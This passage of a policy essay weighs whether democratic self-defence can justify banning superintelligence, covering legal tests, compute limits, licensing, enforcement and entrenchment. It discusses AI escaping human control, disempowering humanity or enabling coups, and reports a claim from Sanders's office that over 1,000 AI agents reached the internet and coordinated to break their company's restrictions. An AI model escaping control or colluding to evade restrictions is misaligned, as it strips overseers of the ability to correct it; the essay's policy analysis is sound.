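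Forecasts of when superintelligence might arrive vary widely. Rost cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047. Earlier surveys had given dates from the mid-2050s to the late 2060s, depending on how the question was worded. The heads of AI companies whom Stix and colleagues quote expected human-level or better AI between 2026 and 2030. These executives know more than outsiders about unreleased systems, but they have an incentive to impress investors. The 2023 survey predates three years of rapid progress, and the acceleration METR found is a reason to trust the later dates less.

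Estimates of the danger are even less stable. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, as saying he would advise governments to assume a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. He also said in 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50 per cent. These figures show that a well-informed person takes the danger seriously, but they vary too much to establish how probable it is. They also concern extinction more than the loss of self-government.

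Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a more moderate position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system, for example, still has to retrain its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and persuade patients to trust it. Kapoor and his co-authors take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

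METR relies on well-specified tasks, and governing a country is extremely open-ended work, so that last point is hard to dismiss. The argument about institutions is strongest against a sudden seizure of power or loss of control. If it is right, people also have time to resist gradual displacement, for instance through labour law or limits on which decisions officials may delegate. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on rapid change. Even if each ministry takes ten years to hand its work to AI, citizens may still find at the end that the government no longer needs them. Much depends on whether institutions change to keep people in charge or mainly to cut costs. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for institutional reform and regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

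### AI that helps people govern themselves

AI might also make democracies stronger. The handbook that Pournaras and colleagues introduce contains 34 chapters by 59 authors, many of whom propose ways to do this. People with little education often struggle in public debates because they do not know the expected vocabulary. A language model could explain an official document to them in plain words and help them turn their own experience into an argument. Another proposed assistant would check facts, summarise comments from many citizens and point out contradictions. AI could also help people delegate their votes to someone who shares their views.

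Some of the ideas have been tested more than others. In the Swiss city of Aarau, voting methods designed to be fairer produced more winning proposals and represented more voters, though the benefit came more from how the city counted votes than from AI. In other chapters, it is still an open question whether language models can reason consistently enough to take part in deliberation. Several contributors insist that AI should assist human judgement rather than replace it, and warn about bias, false information and surveillance.

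This work is evidence against the claim that AI as such is incompatible with self-government. It could also make displacement less likely, since better informed and organised citizens can defend their influence sooner. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the proposals assume that people can recognise when an AI assistant has misled them and stop using it. The proposals also improve how citizens reach decisions, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments will have less and less reason to carry those decisions out.

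## Whether democratic self-defence can justify banning superintelligence

Most people who want to ban superintelligence do not object to AI that helps citizens govern themselves. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) told governments to halt the most dangerous AI research but praised "controllable AI tools" that help scientists and cure diseases. The ban proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ on which AI to prohibit, and only some of them appeal to self-government as well as to survival.

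### What campaigners want to ban, and why

The best-known proposal for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre leads, published in October 2025. Its preamble gives both reasons, listing disempowerment and the loss of freedom and control as dangers alongside extinction.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes what such a ban might look like. Under its draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone using more than 10²² would need permission. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so companies could no longer train some kinds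 of model that people already use, though everyone could keep the existing ones.

The draft would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At half their top speed, 16 of these chips would need two to four years to reach 10²⁴ steps, so a small hidden cluster would be little help in breaking the main limit. The same chips would pass 10²² steps in a week or two, so the permission rule would be much harder to enforce.

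MIRI's researchers base their argument mainly on human survival. They fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity, and expect extinction to follow. They also mention that AI could help a few people gain extreme power, but they count this among the dangers that humanity can probably survive. Someone who cares about self-government would rank this danger higher, because humanity could survive and still live under a dictatorship for ever.

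Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, adds a national security argument. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) warns of systems that could overpower any government's security forces. In September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, he urged governments not to wait for another warning. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill that month for similar reasons. Writing for PoliticsHome, he called a superintelligence "a threat actor in its own right", as dangerous to the country that built it as to any other. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the bill, and that the government refused.

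American legislators have appealed to democracy more openly. When Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill with Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, he objected to leaving humanity's future to a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" and said that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future" (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, reflects this concern in its definition of superintelligence, which includes any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill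 to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

Several writers also start from self-government. Aguirre's essay *Control Inversion* argues that superintelligent AI would absorb power instead of granting it, and *How to not build AGI* (2025), a chapter of his *Keep the Future Human*, denies that human-level AI is inevitable. Marshall, in an essay on human sovereignty, worries about machines taking over key decisions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks that a few people controlling superhuman AI would contradict "the very principle of democracy". Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence could preserve liberal democracy only if it answered to democratic institutions. If nobody can make it do so, they argue, the best remaining outcome is enlightened despotism,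 which they think the American founders would have detested.

Nobody appears to have connected this worry to militant democracy by name. Searches of the web, the news and preprint servers in December 2026, including one in German, found only related work. *Can AI Save Democracy?* (Wordliczek, 2026) discusses militant democracy alongside "cyberocracy", or government that relies on data. Ukrow, in *Wehrhafte Demokratie 4.0*, applies the German version of the doctrine to a poorly regulated internet, and Simon relates it to powers that governments acquire in secret. Pfeffer, Pfeffer and Nemitz (2026), in *The Open Future and its Enemies*, want to protect free societies from an "AI dictatorship", but they think an alliance of very rich companies and very powerful states could create one without superintelligence. Anyone who uses the doctrine to defend a ban therefore has to extend tests that judges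 and theorists designed for parties and governments.

### A company near Munich

Suppose a company near Munich is training a system that it expects to surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks within two years. It has the money and chips to finish. Its chief executive supports elections and tells interviewers that parliaments should govern AI. The company's safety staff estimate a 10 per cent chance that people will permanently lose control of the system. Parliament passes a law forbidding the training, and the company sues.

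| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| German (2017) | The organisation is a party | Does not fit |
| | It aims to abolish or weaken human dignity, democracy or the rule of law | Fails, because the company supports all three |
| | It works systematically towards that aim | Fails, because its systematic work has another aim |
| | Specific and weighty indications suggest that it might succeed | Passes, if success means building the system |
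| Refah | The law gives clear notice | Passes if parliament defines superintelligence well |
| | The restriction has a legitimate aim | Passes, on public safety and other people's rights |
| | The danger is sufficiently imminent | Doubtful |
| | The acts and statements are the organisation's own | Passes, because the company ordered the training |
| | They give a clear picture of a society incompatible with democracy | Fails on its statements, may pass on its product |
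| | The consequences are proportionate | Depends on the alternatives |
| Two-condition | The threat is to democracy's survival | Passes if a serious risk is enough |
| | The restriction would work, and nothing milder would | Unsettled |

Article 9(2) of Germany's Basic Law fits this case more closely than the rule on parties. It prohibits associations directed against the constitutional order, and the statute that implements it also covers companies. But "directed against" again requires hostility, so the company near Munich would escape this rule too. Oddly, judges would clear both the NPD, which wanted to abolish democracy but had no chance of doing so, and a company that might well end democracy without wanting to.

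The Refah test also applies only by analogy. Refah relied on freedom of association, whereas a company would rely mostly on its property rights, which the European Convention protects less strictly. Imminence is the hardest requirement to apply, because several things would have to happen after training before self-government ended. The system would have to work, and then either escape control or receive enough authority to make human decisions irrelevant, whereas Refah needed only to win an election. If the danger is the system's existence, it is two years away, but nobody can say when a loss of self-government would occur.

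The two-condition test fits superintelligence best because Theuns's first condition concerns the threat, not the motives of whoever poses it. He had no reason to settle whether a 10 per cent chance counts as an existential threat. A court can compare a party with the many that have banned elections after taking power, but it has no earlier superintelligences to use for comparison.

### Danger without an enemy

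The most obvious obstacle is that the company has no bad intentions, while both courts look for an organisation that rejects democracy. This requirement protects people from punishment for the accidental effects of what they say. It also directs judges to useful evidence, because a party's programme is a fairly good guide to what it would do in office.

For a machine, the maker's aims are much poorer evidence of future behaviour. MIRI's researchers point out that engineers train an AI by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from these numbers how the system will act in a new situation. A company may sincerely want a system that defers to parliament and still build one that does not. The state would therefore learn more from testing the system than from reading the company's mission statement.

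Some developers also foresee the result without wanting it. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he thought nobody could stop it. Article 21 requires that someone seek to abolish self-government. He doesn't seek that, yet he is helping to build something that he expects to do it. Criminal law can punish people who don't want the harm they risk. For example, a court can convict a driver of reckless driving for racing past a school, even if he has no wish to hit a child.

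Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that the American bill covers reckless as well as intentional conduct. The objection has some force. Recklessness is a fair standard only if the law specifies in advance what is dangerous, as a speed limit does for drivers, and AI researchers disagree about which experiments are dangerous.

Searching a company's papers for hostility to democracy would not help much either. Lovely describes an old Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that pictured the company's better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has since written that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. A court following Refah would have to decide which of the two represents the company's position, and would learn little about the company's models by doing so.

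Dropping the intent requirement creates a different problem, because many inventions have harmed democracy by accident. Television helped demagogues, and social media may have made it harder for opponents to agree on facts. If unintended harm were enough, a government could ban almost any medium it disliked, so the limit has to depend on the kind of damage. Voters who think television has coarsened politics can elect a government that will regulate it, so television doesn't meet the existential threat condition. The company's system meets the condition only if it could leave voters unable to regulate anything. Markovitch's rule against changes that end all further change makes the same distinction.

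Superintelligence is also a technology rather than a political opponent, which on balance makes a ban easier to defend. Cliteur and Rijpkema objected to Loewenstein's comparison with war because a party with voters belongs to the democracy it threatens, but a machine has no voters. Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman's objection that someone must arbitrarily decide who the enemy is is also much weaker against a rule that forbids everyone, including the government, to build superintelligence.

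But some people sincerely think humanity should hand its future to a benevolent AI, and they might found a party to argue for it. A ban on superintelligence gives the state no reason to silence them. It even weakens the case for banning their party, because the party could not carry out its programme until it had persuaded a majority to repeal the law.

### Waiting for certainty

The defender has to deal with uncertainty about whether and when the company's system would end self-government. The German standard is lenient about whether a threat would be realised, since it requires only weighty indications that a party might succeed. There are such indications that the company could build something very powerful. The evidence that this would end human self-government rests much more on theory and on failures of present systems.

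Some of that evidence also comes from people with a commercial interest in superintelligence. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Forecasting superintelligence can attract investors and flatter the forecaster. A court therefore has good reason to discount the predictions that the company near Munich makes about its own success, but less reason to discount warnings from staff who would lose their jobs if the government acted on them.

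The usual reply to uncertainty is that a mistaken ban is easier to correct than a mistaken permission. If parliament bans a harmless system, people lose some benefits for a few years and can then lift the ban, but if it permits a system that takes power from them, they have no later vote in which to reverse the decision. Van den Bergh's argument about parties had the same structure, and it supports caution even when such a loss of power is much less likely than not.

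This reply doesn't account for people who cannot wait for the technology. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower families' costs. Someone who dies of a disease that a delayed system would have cured also suffers an irreversible loss. The defender can answer that a nation that loses patients can still change its policy, while one that has lost self-government cannot. That is true, but accepting the argument means ranking a people's power to decide above some people's lives.

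The difference between the two mistakes is also not enough to justify a ban, because the same reasoning would support banning anything with even a one-in-a-billion chance of irreversibly ending democracy. A defender of the ban needs evidence that distinguishes superintelligence from such remote risks, and the German court's standard of "specific and weighty indications" seems a sensible minimum.

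The case for acting early is stronger with AI than with elections, because a state that waits for the last safe moment to act may miss it. An election has a date, and polls usually show a party's rise, but a company can train an AI system in secret and may not know itself what the system can do. According to Sanders's office, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet in 2026 and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

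A government could use the argument from democratic self-defence to justify indefinite emergency powers. West Germany's ban on its Communist Party shows how easily a state can act too early. To avoid that mistake, a ban needs a trigger that comes well before the danger but that nobody can stretch to cover whatever the government dislikes.

The American bill shows how hard it is to write a ban on superintelligence. According to Reason, it forbids anyone to develop, possess or fund an AI with a "precursor characteristic", which is one that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of the six listed characteristics is the ability to automate AI research or speed it up greatly. The sponsors say that present models can already automate such research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw AI that companies use today. The first part of the bill's definition of superintelligence also covers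 AI that only matches people across a broad range of tasks. MIRI's limits on computing are cruder, since no one knows how much computing makes a system dangerous, but an inspector can count arithmetic steps without guessing what the resulting system could lead to.

### Restricting research instead of votes

If parliament banned the company's training run, everyone near Munich could still vote, stand for office and join a party. This makes a ban on superintelligence easier to justify than a ban on a party. Under Theuns's definition, neither a ban on superintelligence nor a law against party uniforms is militant. His two conditions would then not strictly apply, and the ban would have to meet only the ordinary standards for economic regulation.

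Those standards leave parliaments a lot of discretion. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the Bundestag brought forward the closure of Germany's nuclear power stations, although German reactors were no more dangerous than before. The Constitutional Court largely upheld the law in 2016, but found that the owners deserved compensation for some of their losses. Human cloning has also been a crime in Germany since 1991, and nobody thought that either the cloning ban or the nuclear law needed a theory of democratic self-defence.

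Research is a harder case than electricity. The Basic Law expressly allows parliament to limit many rights, but not freedom of research, so the state can restrict research only to protect something else of constitutional rank, such as human life or democracy. The argument from self-government is therefore useful even for ordinary legislation, because it would help a government defend a ban against a scientist who had shown that the system was very unlikely to kill anyone.

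The penalties also bring a ban closer to the measures that Theuns worried about. Sanders and Casar would impose a "corporate death penalty" on companies that break the law, and 20 years in prison is a long sentence for running a computer program. If judges relaxed their scrutiny because nobody had lost the right to vote, they could overlook how much liberty the law took from the few people it affected. Kuo's warning about Taiwan, that the label "militant democracy" invites leniency, also applies here.

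So a ban needs more justification than an ordinary safety rule but less than dissolving a party. Even if the strict form of the necessity condition does not bind parliament, a court would still ask whether a milder measure would be enough.

### Licences, pauses, evaluators and capability limits

Aguirre's statement lists several measures short of a complete ban. The first is licensing, which would require companies to guarantee that a system is controllable and safe before developing it and again before releasing it. He also wants liability for companies, including criminal liability for executives whose systems cause serious harm.

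Liability can hardly replace a ban. It deters people who expect to be sued, and nobody could win a lawsuit in a country whose courts had lost their power. It could still make companies more careful with the weaker systems that come before superintelligence.

A licence is milder than a ban only if an applicant could get one. MIRI's researchers think that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, including the regulators who would assess the applications. If they are right, an honest licensing office would refuse everyone, which would amount to a ban. If they are wrong, a licence would let the company near Munich continue once it had proved its case. That seems an advantage over a flat prohibition, because new evidence could change the outcome. But a system that is safe and under its owner's control can still threaten self-government. An office that checked only whether a system did what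 its owner wanted could license one that would help its owner carry out a coup.

Outside evaluators burden the company less than a licensing system would, but they can only supply information and have no power to stop anything. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods also suggest that evaluation alone would not protect a democracy from a superintelligence. Evaluators could tell parliament when to impose stricter measures, provided they could detect the danger and publish their findings.

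A temporary pause would preserve more freedom than an open-ended ban and would give researchers time to improve their tests, but the danger may remain when the pause ends. MIRI's researchers estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the leading Chinese company caught up. An agreement binding only the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years.

That estimate is also a problem for national bans. A British or German ban might fail Theuns's necessity condition, because it would not prevent a company in California from building the same system. A defender could answer that a national ban makes a treaty more likely, or that it removes at least one possible builder, which matters if any builder might lose control of the system or seize power at home. Sobel's supporters want both a national ban and a treaty, and asked the government to use Britain's G20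 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. But if a ban works only when other countries join, a court would be entitled to ask for some sign that they will.

MIRI proposes a global agreement, with China as a founding member of its governing council. This may be the only way to make a ban effective. But it is an uncomfortable way to defend self-government, because a one-party state would help enforce on democracies a ban that they justify by their citizens' right to choose. However, democracies have signed arms treaties with dictatorships before, and their citizens kept the right to withdraw.

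The limits that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026 are the most interesting alternative to a ban because they share its purpose. AI companies would agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. If this worked, people would get more of the benefits that Castro describes and could still overrule their machines.

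An agreement among companies is fragile because each has a reason to interpret its own measurements generously, and a company that breaks the agreement gains the most when the others keep it. A parliament could fix some of this by writing the limits into law and having someone else do the measuring. The harder problem is that the limits can rise. Each increase might look safe compared with the last, but after ten of them people might depend on a system they could no longer judge. Rost expects a well-behaved system's authority to grow this way. A fixed limit below superintelligence would avoid this problem, but it would be a ban with a more precise definition.

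Parliaments could also restrict what officials delegate to AI systems, without restricting the technology itself. A law might require a human minister to make certain decisions, and human soldiers to approve the use of force. Such rules would protect better against gradual displacement than a ban on superintelligence would, because displacement can begin with weaker systems, but they would do little to stop a system that had escaped or an owner who ignored the law.

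Each milder measure has a different gap, so a fair comparison sets the ban against several of them combined. If the company near Munich had to pass outside evaluation, stay below a legal limit on capability, and sell to the state only for uses that officials could reverse, a complete ban would be unnecessary, provided everyone obeyed and the tests were reliable. The case for a ban therefore depends heavily on whether reliable tests can exist for a system more capable than its testers. Nobody has such tests at present, which favours forbidding at least the last stage of development until somebody does. It does not favour the American bill's wider prohibition on existing abilities, because governments have hardly tried the milder measures on present systems.

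### The cost of policing a ban

A ban could damage the democracy it is supposed to protect. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that governments trying to reduce the dangers of AI might resort to intense surveillance and keep the technology in the hands of a trusted minority. MIRI's researchers concede that their proposed treaty would create some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more.

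For now, a state could enforce a ban without watching many people. Miotti points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The data centres that train AI use as much electricity as a small city, and analysts have followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite pictures. Inspectors could concentrate on a few dozen sites, which would be far less intrusive than West Germany's campaign against communism.

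Enforcement would become more intrusive as the technology improved. Miotti expects better algorithms and smaller chips to make monitoring difficult, perhaps impossible, within a few years, and concludes that governments should act quickly. A ban passed quickly would still face the same difficulty later. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 10²¹ after ten years. That is below the level at which MIRI's treaty requires permission, and 16 of today's chips could do that much computing in a day or two. The state would then have to inspect much smaller computers or stop enforcing the ban.

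MIRI's researchers would slow this down by also restricting research into better algorithms, which makes the ban more troubling. Chip factories are hard to hide, and regulating them raises few concerns about free speech, but an algorithm is an idea that someone can work out on paper and publish. The United States has tried to control ideas of this kind. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, even though the writer had relied on public sources. It dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed similar material. The episode suggests that secrecy laws are a poor way to contain an idea, and that governments use them anyway. MIRI's draft would keep the restrictions narrow at first, but allows them to be extended to other approaches to AI that seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

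The choice of guardian also matters. Sanders and Casar would give enforcement to a new cabinet department with a board of expert advisers. The president appoints and can dismiss the head of a cabinet department, so it would be less independent than the courts that Rijpkema and Schupmann want. The department would monitor advanced AI throughout its life and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so its staff would learn a great deal about the most powerful systems in the country. A president who wanted such a system for himself could use that knowledge to find one.

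Several precautions would reduce these harms. The ban could cover the armed forces and intelligence services as well as companies, since a government that exempted itself would create the concentration of power the ban was meant to prevent. Courts, rather than the department, could decide whether a project broke the law. Inspectors could monitor only chips, power supplies and training runs, not researchers' conversations or political opinions. These limits would let some violations go undetected, particularly once small computers became powerful enough for the banned work, and a parliament would then have to choose between tolerating more violations and allowing more surveillance.

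## Whether such a ban may be made permanent

As chips and algorithms improve, every parliament that keeps a ban on superintelligence will have to decide again how much surveillance to accept to enforce it. A parliament that makes the ban permanent makes that decision for people who will know far more about the technology. The law that stopped the company near Munich could therefore be justified today even if making it permanent would be a mistake.

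### Three ways to write the ban

Parliament could pass the ban as an ordinary statute. It could write a conditional prohibition and require more than a simple majority to change the terms for lifting it. Or it could put the ban in an eternity clause.

| Design | Does it keep later choice possible? | If the ban turns out to be a mistake | If lifting it would be a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | Yes, until a majority lifts it and loses control | A simple majority can repeal it | One careless majority is enough |
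| Conditional prohibition | Yes, if the terms require that people can still overrule the system | People can lift it by meeting the terms, or change the terms with more effort | The terms and the larger majority both stand in the way |
| Eternity clause | It prevents a handover, but also rules out a superintelligence that people could control | No lawful remedy | No majority can lawfully lift it |

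The best precedent for the conditional design is the ban on mining in Antarctica. The countries that govern the continent by treaty adopted it in 1991 with no end date, so it needs no renewal, but they left legal ways to end it. Until 2048 they can lift the ban only unanimously. After that, any of them may call a conference to review it, where a large majority could change the rules, but the ban stays in force unless binding rules on mining are ready to replace it.

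Badly chosen terms can turn a conditional prohibition into a permanent ban. "Broad scientific consensus" might never arrive if a determined minority of scientists can withhold it. The ban might also prevent the research needed to satisfy its terms. A draft treaty quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because nobody knows how much more progress would produce it. To show that people could control such a system, a scientist would probably have to build something close to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expects a postponement of potentially decades, which is plausible only if researchers are allowed to work on the problem in the meantime. The terms should therefore specify which experiments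 remain legal and who supervises them.

The United States once wrote a ban on a product into its constitution. The Eighteenth Amendment outlawed the sale of "intoxicating liquors" from January 1920, and Americans repealed it in December 1933. They could do so because the amendment was hard, but not impossible, to change. If its drafters had added an eternity clause making it unamendable, the only lawful way out would have been for judges to interpret "intoxicating liquors" narrowly enough to exclude drinks such as beer.

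### Why a simple majority may not be enough

The best argument for entrenching the ban is that lifting it might be the last decision people make for themselves. A majority that hands control to a superintelligence cannot take it back, just as a rowing club that has abolished its meetings cannot vote to restore them. If a democracy may forbid the abolition of elections, it seems it may also forbid handing over control, for the same reason.

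A statute protects people only if every later parliament keeps it, whereas a single repeal could be enough to lose control for good. Suppose each new parliament has a one-in-twenty chance of repealing the ban by mistake. Over fifteen parliaments, or about sixty years, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 54 per cent. (The repeal would do no harm if nobody built anything before the next parliament reversed it, but companies would have every reason to hurry.)

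The loss could also last longer than earlier dictatorships have. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of a longer paper, says that death naturally limits how long any set of values lasts, because new generations replace the old. AI systems do not age, and their owners can copy them exactly. A ruler who could see further ahead than his opponents would also be less likely to lose power through a mistake. These are forecasts, but they give some reason to think that people could not recover from the loss.

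Agreement is also easier to reach early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the present to a veil of ignorance, since nobody yet knows who will hold power once AI has advanced much further. The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if they win the race to superintelligence. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. Once one side has won, it has no reason to make that promise. Within a country, almost everyone would agree today that no small group may seize the government, but the people who stand to gain from AI will resist such rules more strongly as they find out who they are.

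Uncertainty about who would win the race is already limited, because a handful of companies and two governments know that they are ahead. That uncertainty is also a reason to bind everyone soon, but not to bind them permanently. If a rule outlasts the race by a century, the fact that its makers did not know who would win does nothing to justify keeping it.

### A ban is only one means of keeping control

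The argument from self-government protects people's power to decide, and a ban on superintelligence is only a means to that end. If engineers learned to build a system that people could reliably overrule, dismiss and do without, the ban would lose its justification.

This seems to me the decisive objection to an eternity clause, and much of it comes from the ban's own supporters.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book behind many of the ban proposals, limits its claim to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques, so different techniques would need a separate argument. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the book's website, answers no. It guesses that holding humanity at its present level forever would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", and says that doing so would be a poor choice even without such control, because our descendants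 deserve to become whatever they wish.

A defender of a permanent ban might reply that nobody will ever be able to control a system so much more capable than its overseers. Rost's analysis gives this some support, since he expects several of the difficulties to persist however engineers build the system. But this is much stronger than the claim that present methods are inadequate, because it also requires predicting what future engineers will be able to do.

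It is also hard to know how much later generations would lose if a permanent ban were a mistake. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre argues that AI built as a tool can provide almost everything people want, and that limits on computing would lead companies to make smaller systems better and more specialised. If he is right, later generations would lose little. His argument may well hold for the next twenty years, but to support an eternity clause it would also have to hold for the next two hundred.

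### Entrenching the principle instead

A constitution could entrench human control and leave the means of securing it to ordinary law. The clause might forbid anyone to transfer public power to a person or system unless the people could take it back, in practice as well as in law. Germany's Constitutional Court already applies a similar rule to the transfer of powers to the European Union. Under such a clause, parliament could ban superintelligence while it was uncontrollable and lift the ban if that changed.

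The principle also covers AI-enabled coups and gradual displacement, which a ban on superintelligence could miss.

This answers most of the objection, but it gives great power to whoever interprets the clause. Turkish judges treated the headscarf as a threat to secularism, and another court might treat software that sorts tax returns as a threat to human control. Governments can also interpret a principle so narrowly that it forbids very little. Since 1947, Japan's constitution has included a pledge never to maintain armed forces. Japan has not amended that article, but it has a large, modern military because its governments read the text as allowing self-defence.

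Unamendable clauses may also act too late to stop a superintelligence. Schupmann cites the legal scholar Rivka Weill's observation that these clauses work retroactively, by invalidating an amendment that parliament has already passed. That is soon enough for a bad amendment because a court can still declare it void, but a superintelligence that has already been built may not obey a court that declares it unlawful. The principle therefore needs to be backed by a ban already in force, which stops anyone from building such a system before the guardian has examined the evidence.

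People could try to make the principle permanent by having an AI enforce it, but that would defeat its purpose. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes how people could train an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks) to understand and enforce a constitution. They would store copies in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that its successors had not drifted. The paper includes democratic decision-making and a ban on weapons of mass destruction among the goals that such systems could preserve. But if an AI enforced human control against people who wanted to change the rule, people would no longer be in control.

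By comparison, a human eternity clause is less permanent than its name suggests, because judges die and a people can adopt a new constitution, lawfully or otherwise. This makes the clause a weaker protection, but also less objectionable.

### People who would rather be ruled by AI

Suppose that in 2090 a large majority wants a superintelligence to govern. They have studied the evidence for years, nobody has deceived them, and they know they could never remove it from power. An entrenched principle of human control would still forbid them to go ahead, because of a decision made by people who died before most of them were born. Paine would have considered it tyranny for the dead to bind the living in this way.

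The principle still allows voters who want AI rule most of what they want. They may let the system draft every law and follow its advice on every question, as long as they can stop. If they are still satisfied after ten years, they can renew the arrangement, which would be good evidence that AI rule suits them. But they may not give up the power to end it. If they did, nobody could later tell whether people stayed under AI rule because they liked it or because they could not leave, as with Mill's example of a person who sells himself into slavery. The majority would also be deciding for the minority who voted no and for every child.

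This is a good reply to people who want AI rule for its results, but some may want it because it is irrevocable. A government that can dismiss an AI can also threaten it or replace it with a more obliging model. People who had lived through two AI-enabled coups might reasonably want a guardian that no politician could interfere with. Democracies make judges hard to dismiss for the same reason. The difference is one of degree, since people can change even the most independent court by amending the constitution, but after two coups that difference might not seem very important.

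If everyone alive agreed, only the children's objection would remain, since there would be no minority left to object. It is hard to see how the children's objection could ever be met, because there will always be more children. A defender of the principle has to accept that it sometimes overrides a sincere and well-informed wish because granting that wish would override everyone else's wishes afterwards.

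A related objection is that present democracy may not be the best government possible. Someone in 1700 who entrenched the best constitution then known would probably have entrenched a monarchy. Nitzschner complains in The Loop that militant democracy favours whatever institutions already exist, and this objection is stronger when the protection is permanent. He argues that a democracy never settles its institutions once and for all, and that even the most basic ones should remain open to change.

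The drafters can meet much of this by leaving present institutions, such as parliaments, parties and elections, out of the clause. Later generations could then replace all three with citizens chosen by lot, or with something nobody has thought of, provided they could change their minds again. The clause would still rule out a government by AI that was better than any human one and could not be undone. That is a real loss if such a government is possible. But keeping control lets people go on looking for better government and correct a bad choice, which they could not do after giving it up.

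### Four faults and their safeguards

Party bans and loyalty checks went wrong in several recurring ways, and a long-lasting ban on superintelligence would be exposed to all of them.

A vague phrase like "materially advance" could be applied more and more widely, as West Germany's undefined term "anti-constitutional" was, since faster chips and better textbooks both advance AI. The safeguard is to ban only the building and running of systems that surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks, with a measurable trigger that an inspector can apply. *From Slaves to Synths?* expresses doubt that the law can easily define likeness to a human mind in computational terms, and warns that a prohibition may drive the work underground or offshore. A limit on computing power is easier to apply, but it goes out of date as algorithms improve, so it belongs in a statute that parliament can update rather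 than in an eternity clause.

As in Bangladesh, a government could both write the ban and enforce it. With AI, it would be tempted to forbid superintelligence to everyone but itself. *The perpetual technological cage* describes a future in which the United States and China build superintelligence, then prevent all other countries from doing so, by force if necessary, permanently limiting their technical progress. The ban's guardian should be independent of governments and AI companies, with its own budget, members who serve a single fixed term, and no shares in the industry. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that only an independent founder can write rules that bind the powerful, and that civil society should build an alternative. But some civil society groups exist to campaign for the ban, so the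 guardian would need to be independent of them too. It would also need experts, many of whom have worked for the companies it would be judging.

A ban can outlast the danger that justified it, as the one on West Germany's Communists did. The safeguard is a review at fixed intervals, perhaps every five years, but much depends on what happens if parliament fails to act. If the ban lapsed unless renewed, as Jefferson wanted for all laws, a deadlock over the budget could legalise superintelligence by accident. But if every measure continued by default, inspectors might keep powers that nobody would still grant them. A sensible compromise is to let the core ban continue until parliament votes to lift it, while surveillance powers expire unless parliament renews them.

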